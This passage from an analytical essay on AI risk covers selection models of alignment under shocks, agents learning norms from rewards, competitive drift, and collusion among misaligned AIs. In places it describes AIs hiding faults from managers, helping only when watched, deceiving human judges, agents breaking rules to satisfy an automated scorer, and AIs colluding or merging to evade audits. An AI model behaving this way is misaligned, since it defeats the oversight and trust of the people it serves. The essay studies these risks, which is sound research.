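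In this model, AIs that cannot restore themselves at all can't drive people to extinction. As the human population falls, fewer people are left to restore AIs, so shocks shrink the AI population and it does less harm to people.

When AIs can restore themselves and people's ability to restore them grows with the human population, luck may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred. In 52 per cent of them, alignment passed the level needed for human survival within ten human generations. One successful run had five shocks in the first human generation, and a failed run had one. The five early shocks slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to become more useful to it.

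Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of shock rates, costs and accuracies. Alignment was sufficient for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of them, even though they assumed that AIs never restore themselves. Adding a 20 per cent reward for helpful AIs in normal times raised this to 36.4 per cent. Nobody knows the realistic range for any of the inputs, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival. For example, we have no record of shocks that destroy every AI instance that people don't restore. But the comparison suggests that regular rewards help much more than the prospect of rescue.

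### What the model leaves out

The AIs in the model earn money and use it to make more AIs, and nobody owns them. This assumes away Davidson's main objection to gradual disempowerment, that the profits of automated firms belong to people who can spend them. An owner who took 30 per cent of every instance's output would slow the growth of all lineages equally, but the model doesn't include what happens to that money. The results therefore apply better to AIs that control their own earnings, or to firms whose owners reinvest everything, than to today's companies.

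The model also treats the cost of helping, *c*, as fixed, but in practice it would depend on the competition. A lineage that gives up 5 per cent of its resources in a quiet market may lose only 5 per cent of its growth. In a close race for one large contract, it could lose nearly all of its growth by giving up the same amount. As *c* approaches 1, the aligned share that selection favours falls to *p* at best, or 2 per cent in the running example. Races for a large prize would then weaken helpfulness as much as they weaken human checks.

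Even the 40 per cent figure should be read with caution, because it measures how often instances help and not how much each act matters. An AI that helped a thousand people and then disabled a power station would still score very well. The figure also depends on the length of a generation. If developers retrained a lineage twice as often, and it still gave up 5 per cent of its resources each time, the chance of a shock per generation and the hedge would both halve.

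Lo and Zhao assume that instances of a lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies of one model often behave alike, however, and an appendix considers the extreme case in which they all act the same way. A lineage then can't spread its risk, so selection favours either full alignment or none. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.05 and no self-restoration, the threshold between these outcomes is a targeting accuracy of about 92.5 per cent. Compared with independent behaviour, identical behaviour lowers the aligned share from 27.75 per cent to zero when accuracy is 90 per cent, and raises it from about 35 per cent to 100 per cent when accuracy is 95 per cent. Small improvements in how well people judge AIs could therefore matter much more than the main formula suggests.

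The AIs in the model don't plan ahead. An AI that understood why people restored it might help only when someone was watching, or persuade people to pay for its backups. An AI that was really trying to serve people could instead refuse to become independent of them. Selection would still act on the results, but the refusal might last long enough for people to respond. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out strategy, and present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

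### Learning what people reward

Lo and Zhao decide in advance which acts count as helpful. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies how an AI might learn this from what people reward. In its model, an agent must choose between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct. People sometimes reward one and sometimes the other, and only the copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. As with the AIs that bought oak or ash, the lineage grows fastest if it makes each choice as often as people reward that choice.

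An agent that always completes its task does best in a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the task is done. Its lineage dies out the first time people reward good conduct. Brennan and colleagues relate this to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Those agents had a single measure of success, and the intended route to it was closed for between 30 and 40 per cent of their targets. Brennan and colleagues accept that the incident doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

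Giving an agent a second goal with a fixed weight only partly solves the problem, because a large enough reward can outweigh any rule. An assistant that should never share a certain document will almost certainly share it if the request is urgent enough. Ignoring urgency would make the assistant too reluctant to do useful work.

The third kind of agent counts how often people have rewarded each choice in each situation and acts accordingly. Brennan and colleagues call this *socialization* when people supply the rewards. The agent learns where people make exceptions and where they never do. It doesn't respond to the size of a reward, so making a request more urgent doesn't change its behavior.

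Later training can undo socialization, though. Suppose an agent starts with no preference, which the model treats as one imaginary reward for each choice. After it meets a situation 98 times and people never reward breaking the rule, it breaks the rule 1 per cent of the time. If a developer then trains it in the same situation with a scorer that rewards only completed tasks, the rate of violations rises to 10 per cent after just ten rounds and 50 per cent after 98. Long experience therefore protects the agent much better against a complete reversal than against occasional violations. If one violation could be disastrous, a built-in prohibition is safer, provided its designers got the rule right.

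Brennan and colleagues found similar patterns in small neural networks, which doesn't establish that large language models learn in the same way.

### Where the models disagree

Harris and the two teams agree that selection produces whatever helps AIs reproduce, whether or not it is good for people. In their models, helpfulness has a lasting advantage only if it brings an AI more successors. Brennan and colleagues add that an agent can learn bad values from its environment as easily as good ones.

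Harris's model and Lo and Zhao's model differ on whether selection leaves a mixture of helpful and unhelpful AIs. In Harris's model, under the assumptions that push fitness to its maximum, an AI that gave up growth to help people and got nothing for it in normal times would die out. In Lo and Zhao's model, it can survive because shocks hit every copy at once and people rescue the helpful ones. Harris's model has no such shocks. If people reward helpful AIs well enough in normal times, both models favour helpfulness throughout the population.

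The disagreement about who should judge AIs matters more in practice. Harris prefers automated tests because human judges may reward deception. Lo and Zhao rely on people recognising which AIs have helped them, and Brennan and colleagues show that selecting AIs with an automated scorer can produce ones that ignore every rule the scorer doesn't check.

Harris assumes that capability and deception are independent, so his case against human judges is strongest where an AI can deceive people without becoming less capable. If time spent on flattery left less for useful work, selection might favour a compromise between the two. His proposal also works best for tasks with results that are easy to check, such as delivering timber on time. No simple test can show whether an AI treated the sawmill fairly, so removing human judges would remove any reward for doing so.

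Researchers could compare the proposals by adding shocks to a simulated market. After each shock, either human judges or an automated test would decide which agents to restore, and the agents could mislead the judges about their past conduct. If the agents that people restored became more helpful over many rounds, Lo and Zhao's mechanism would look workable. If those agents only became better at describing themselves as helpful, the result would support Harris's warning, and people would need a reliable record of each AI's conduct before deciding which ones to rescue.

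## How competition among aligned AIs leads to the misaligned cases

A world of aligned AIs competing on behalf of rival owners could be dangerous in itself, lead to a world of misaligned AIs, or both. If it does both, a careless forecaster may count the same disaster twice. Which of these happens depends on how competition affects the AIs, because only some of its effects change their motives.

### Where each route ends

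If only the instructions change, the AIs stay aligned. The furniture maker's directors tell their AI to stop asking questions, and it obeys. Once every rival has done the same, their AIs may strip the forests faster than any of the owners would like. The directors could still stop this if they could agree to. But the reviews they cancelled were also their best chance of noticing a disloyal AI, so this route makes the others harder to detect.

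Retraining can change what an AI is trying to do. For example, one company's AI might learn to hide late deliveries from its manager, while another's might learn to favour whichever supplier makes its reports look good. Each AI learned its fault from its own company's records and has no particular reason to help the other. This leads to a world of misaligned AIs that don't coordinate. But if many companies rent the same model and the developer retrains it for all of them, one fault can reach them all on the same day.

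The effect of a change in the population depends on which AI spreads. An AI that skips checks on timber because its company told it to is still obedient, so its spread makes the population more harmful but not disloyal. If an AI that misleads its own company spreads instead, the population becomes misaligned even though no individual AI has changed.

Selection can also make AIs more alike. In the simulated market that charged agents for tokens, one founder's descendants usually took over. Competition could therefore produce many kinds of misaligned AI at first and later leave only one kind, whose members could act together more easily.

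### War between obedient AIs

A catastrophic war could happen without any drift in the AIs' motives. Two governments could go to war in the first month after they deploy their AIs, before anyone has retrained or replaced them, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with any of the AIs' motives. Better alignment would help only if it also made the AIs better at forecasting and bargaining. The most direct remedies are treaties and slower weapons.

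Forecasters disagree about how to classify an extinction-level war fought with aligned AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts it as misuse because it results from human decisions rather than from an AI seizing power. That label fits better when a leader knowingly gambles with human survival than when a leader trusts bad military advice.

War and drift can still reinforce each other. An army at war will quickly replace any system that loses battles, which speeds up selection. An AI that has learned to exaggerate threats because its commanders rewarded vigilance makes war more likely.

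### What misaligned AIs would need to act together

To cooperate, misaligned AIs that work for different companies would need a common interest, a way to communicate, and a way to enforce agreements. They can have a common interest without sharing a final goal. For example, if a dozen purchasing AIs have each hidden something from their managers, they would all benefit from weaker audits. They could communicate easily because their job is to negotiate with one another.

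Trust is the hardest thing for colluding AIs to establish, because any of them might do better by exposing the rest. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that misaligned AIs would still ally against us. It responds to the hope that people could put these AIs in situations where they benefit from betraying one another, since AIs that don't share our values probably don't share each other's either.

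The engineer Eric Drexler is more hopeful in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He lists conditions that make it harder for AIs to cooperate secretly, and argues that designers can easily arrange them and often have other good reasons to. But his case concerns AIs that answer questions and check each other's answers within a planned system. Competition in a market, which nobody plans, would create only some of those conditions.

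| What makes secret cooperation harder | What happens among competing purchasing AIs |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Many at first, fewer if a few firms take over |
| Different histories and opposed aims | Rival employers, but perhaps the same underlying model |
| Restricted communication | Constant negotiation |
| One-off decisions that others can't observe | Repeated deals with visible results |
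| A plot that fails if anyone refuses to join | Depends on the plot |

Suppose a plot fails if a single AI reports it, and each AI has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If the AIs decide independently, a plot among 12 of them stays secret 28 per cent of the time, and a plot among 50 stays secret 0.5 per cent of the time. If all 50 are copies of one model and always decide alike, it stays secret 90 per cent of the time. Using several developers' models would therefore protect people more than using many copies of one, as long as the developers didn't train them on the same data or reward the same habits.

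AIs might enforce a bargain by merging into one system, which human conspirators can't do. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which two misaligned AIs from rival developers combine into a single new entity, in "something akin to a 'corporate merger'", so that neither can cheat. The scenario isn't evidence that AIs could do this.

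Verifiable promises could help loyal AIs preserve their companies' human checks, but they would work just as well for disloyal AIs that wanted to remove those checks. Repeated dealings and visible conduct also help both kinds of agreement. Research on cooperation among AIs is therefore safest if people can read the agreements the AIs make.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) stresses the benefits of cooperation among AIs, which it expects to make them better at jointly restraining any AI that is selfish or seeks power. That is plausible while most AIs are loyal. After enough drift, the same skill could help the disloyal ones instead, so it matters whether AIs learn to cooperate before or after competition has changed them.

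### Whether people are safe if the AIs don't coordinate

Rivalry among misaligned AIs might protect people. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the economics of rulers and their subjects to misaligned superintelligence. A ruler who takes too much may lose subjects to a neighbour, and one who expects a share of everything they produce in future has a reason to let them prosper. In Thompson's simple model, a misaligned superintelligence that wants wealth stops short of taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions".

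This restraint, like the reciprocity that Hendrycks discusses, lasts only while people have something to offer. Competition could therefore remove people's protection by making them no longer useful.

Others think coordination makes less difference than it seems. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that many misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe while competing with one another, because "what matters is whether *humans* have been left out". The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a plot either, though a plot would make it faster and harder to reverse.

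*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, tentatively concludes that people are safer with many superintelligences than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is on our side. If many survive, it is almost certain that about 10 per cent of them are on our side, and people might survive as junior members of a coalition, as small countries do. The main drawback is that people could become casualties of a long war among AIs, even if many of them are aligned.

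The example assumes that the aligned share stays at 10 per cent. After twenty generations, that share would fall to 1.6 per cent if misaligned AIs spread 10 per cent faster per generation, or rise to 43 per cent if aligned AIs spread 10 per cent faster because people reward them. The case for many AIs therefore depends on whether competition favours aligned or misaligned ones.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model how many AIs will survive. In their simplest model, the leading AI defeats the next one if it can prepare an attack before its rival catches up and prepares a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the rival is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If it is 60 days behind, its defence would not be ready until day 63, so the leading AI defeats it.

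A smaller gap between developers thus makes it more likely that several AIs survive. But in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a small gap also leads the front-runner to abandon its precautions. A government that kept developers close together to prevent one AI from dominating could therefore speed up the drift that makes a world of many AIs dangerous.

### Counting the same risk once

An invented example shows how drift changes an estimate of the risk. Suppose developers have a 70 per cent chance of aligning their AIs at first. If they succeed, competition has a 40 per cent chance of later causing those AIs to drift into misalignment, and people correct the drift in time in half of those cases.

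| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AIs are misaligned from the start | 0.3 | 30% |
| AIs drift, and nobody corrects them in time | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 14% |
| AIs drift, and people correct them in time | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 14% |
| AIs stay aligned | 0.7 × 0.6 | 42% |

The chance of ending up with misaligned AIs is 44 per cent. A forecaster who looks only at whether AIs are aligned when companies first deploy them would put it at 30 per cent and miss nearly a third of the risk.

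The opposite mistake is to count the drift twice. Suppose a forecaster expects misaligned AIs in 44 per cent of possible futures, including 14 per cent in which aligned AIs become misaligned through competition. A list that gives 44 per cent to "misalignment" and another 14 per cent to "competition among aligned AIs" adds up to 58 per cent because it counts those 14 points twice. The forecaster can avoid this by sorting every future the same way, either by how it ends, which puts all 44 points under misalignment, or by how it begins, which gives 30 points to failed alignment and 14 to competition.

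War between AIs that are still aligned is a separate outcome, so it adds to the total chance of catastrophe. Futures with misaligned AIs count towards that total only if they end in catastrophe. If half of them do, they contribute 22 percentage points. If 5 per cent of the other futures end in a catastrophic war, they add 2.8 points, for a total of 24.8 per cent.

None of these numbers is an estimate. The 40 per cent would be especially hard to judge because it applies only to worlds where alignment succeeded at first, perhaps because developers were careful or the problem was easy. Drift might be less likely in those worlds than in a typical one.

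Real forecasts rarely separate these possibilities. In August 2020, 75 AI safety and governance researchers answered a survey that asked them to suppose AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how. On average, they gave about half of the probability to three scenarios in which misaligned AIs take control, 26 per cent to war and deliberate misuse, and 25 per cent to something else. The survey's designers took some care to avoid double counting, for instance by telling respondents to exclude from "misuse" any catastrophe that belonged under "war".

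But the survey had no option for AIs that start out aligned and drift because of competition. Someone who expected this could have put it under one of the misalignment scenarios or under "other", so the results can't show how much of the risk comes from drift. Most respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They answered before the current generation of AI agents existed.

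### A failure of alignment or of coordination

Existing classifications put drift in different places. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse by people, misalignment, and systemic effects of many interactions, and notes that some cases combine the last two. AI Impacts, a research group, lists destructive competition as a separate scenario, driven by selection for whatever behaviour survives well. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) focuses on misaligned AIs that seek power. A footnote mentions interactions among many agents as a third pathway that some scholars have proposed.

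*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) focuses instead on whether the developers were coordinated. One of its categories covers dangerous AI for which no single team is responsible, including systems that emerge from a combination of publicly available algorithms and hardware. The paper calls this build-up "AI pollution". Even a plot among AIs from rival companies could belong in this category, because the AIs' developers were uncoordinated.

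The researcher Katja Grace gives an example that fits several categories. Business owners such as Bob use AIs to plan their strategy, and the AIs eventually turn all the resources in the universe into thriving 21st-century businesses. This suggests misalignment because the result satisfies the AIs' strange values, misuse because Bob knowingly preferred it to a better future for humanity, and an accident because the lawmakers who let Bob decide may never have meant to.

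Christiano would call most drift a failure of alignment, which better techniques could fix, while Critch sees a failure of coordination, which no improvement to one company's AI can prevent. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues write that methods for aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient", and admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

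The two sides are closer than these descriptions suggest. Critch wrote that the problem is a failure "to cooperate on alignment", and that solving it requires skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano replied that they broadly agreed, since coordination also makes people more likely to deploy aligned systems.

The remaining dispute is partly about whether people can keep correcting AIs indefinitely. One commenter on Critch's post imagined AIs that honestly pursue a slightly wrong measure of success, such as profit. Reducing competition may be enough to keep people safe if inspectors and regulators can always correct such AIs. But if small corrections work for a while and then fail, as they do in Christiano's rival story, somebody has to fix the AIs themselves. Nobody yet knows which is true of advanced AI.

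### What researchers should work on

In the invented example, a gain of ten percentage points has very different effects depending on where it comes from.

| Improvement | Chance of misaligned AIs |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Alignment succeeds at first 80% of the time, up from 70% | 36% |
| Drift occurs 30% of the time, down from 40% | 40.5% |
| People correct 60% of drift in time, up from 50% | 41.2% |

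These figures support Christiano's preference for alignment research. They would support it more strongly if better techniques also made AIs less likely to drift. If initial success rose to 80 per cent and drift fell to 30 per cent, the chance of misaligned AIs would be 32 per cent.

However, the ranking changes as alignment research succeeds. If developers initially align their AIs 95 per cent of the time, the chance of ending up with misaligned ones is 24 per cent, and drift accounts for 19 percentage points of that. Reducing drift from 40 to 30 per cent would then lower the chance by 4.75 points, while eliminating all initial failures would lower it by only 4.

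Critch's advice makes most sense if things are heading that way. He argued that trillion-dollar companies already have a strong incentive to make their AIs do what they want, so an additional researcher could do more good by studying how companies and countries might reach agreements. He said he would change his mind if those companies stopped trying. Christiano objected that the companies in Critch's own story do try, and fail so badly that their shareholders end up with nothing.

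Rohin Shah guessed that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but he thought a person's interest in the subject mattered more. Critch agreed about interest. This is sensible advice for a researcher choosing a career, but less useful to a foundation or government dividing a budget. Those funders would need to know what a ten-point improvement of each kind costs, and nobody has measured that.

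### Whether "effectively misaligned" explains anything

The phrase "effectively misaligned" covers obedient AIs in a harmful race, disloyal AIs that ignore one another, and disloyal AIs that conspire. The only thing these cases have in common is that the result no longer serves people, so saying that the AIs became effectively misaligned restates that result without explaining it.

Critch came closer to an explanation when he described the Production Web as misaligned as a whole, though each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep running. On this account, the cause is that people judge each AI separately and set the standard too low. Inspectors could therefore pass every AI in an economy and still miss the problem.

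An experiment could make the phrase more specific. Researchers could run a simulated market until its AIs had stopped serving their owners, then continue it in three versions. In the first, they would replace every AI with the version its owner originally bought and leave the competition unchanged. In the second, they would keep the changed AIs but require every company to restore its human checks. In the third, they would leave the competition unchanged and bring in AIs trained with the best available methods for resisting drift.

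If the original AIs went wrong again in the same way, competition would be one of the causes. If the drift-resistant AIs stayed loyal and their companies survived, Christiano would be right that better technique can fix the problem. If the changed AIs kept misleading their owners after the checks came back, the owners would have ordinary misaligned AIs, and agreeing to compete less would no longer be enough.
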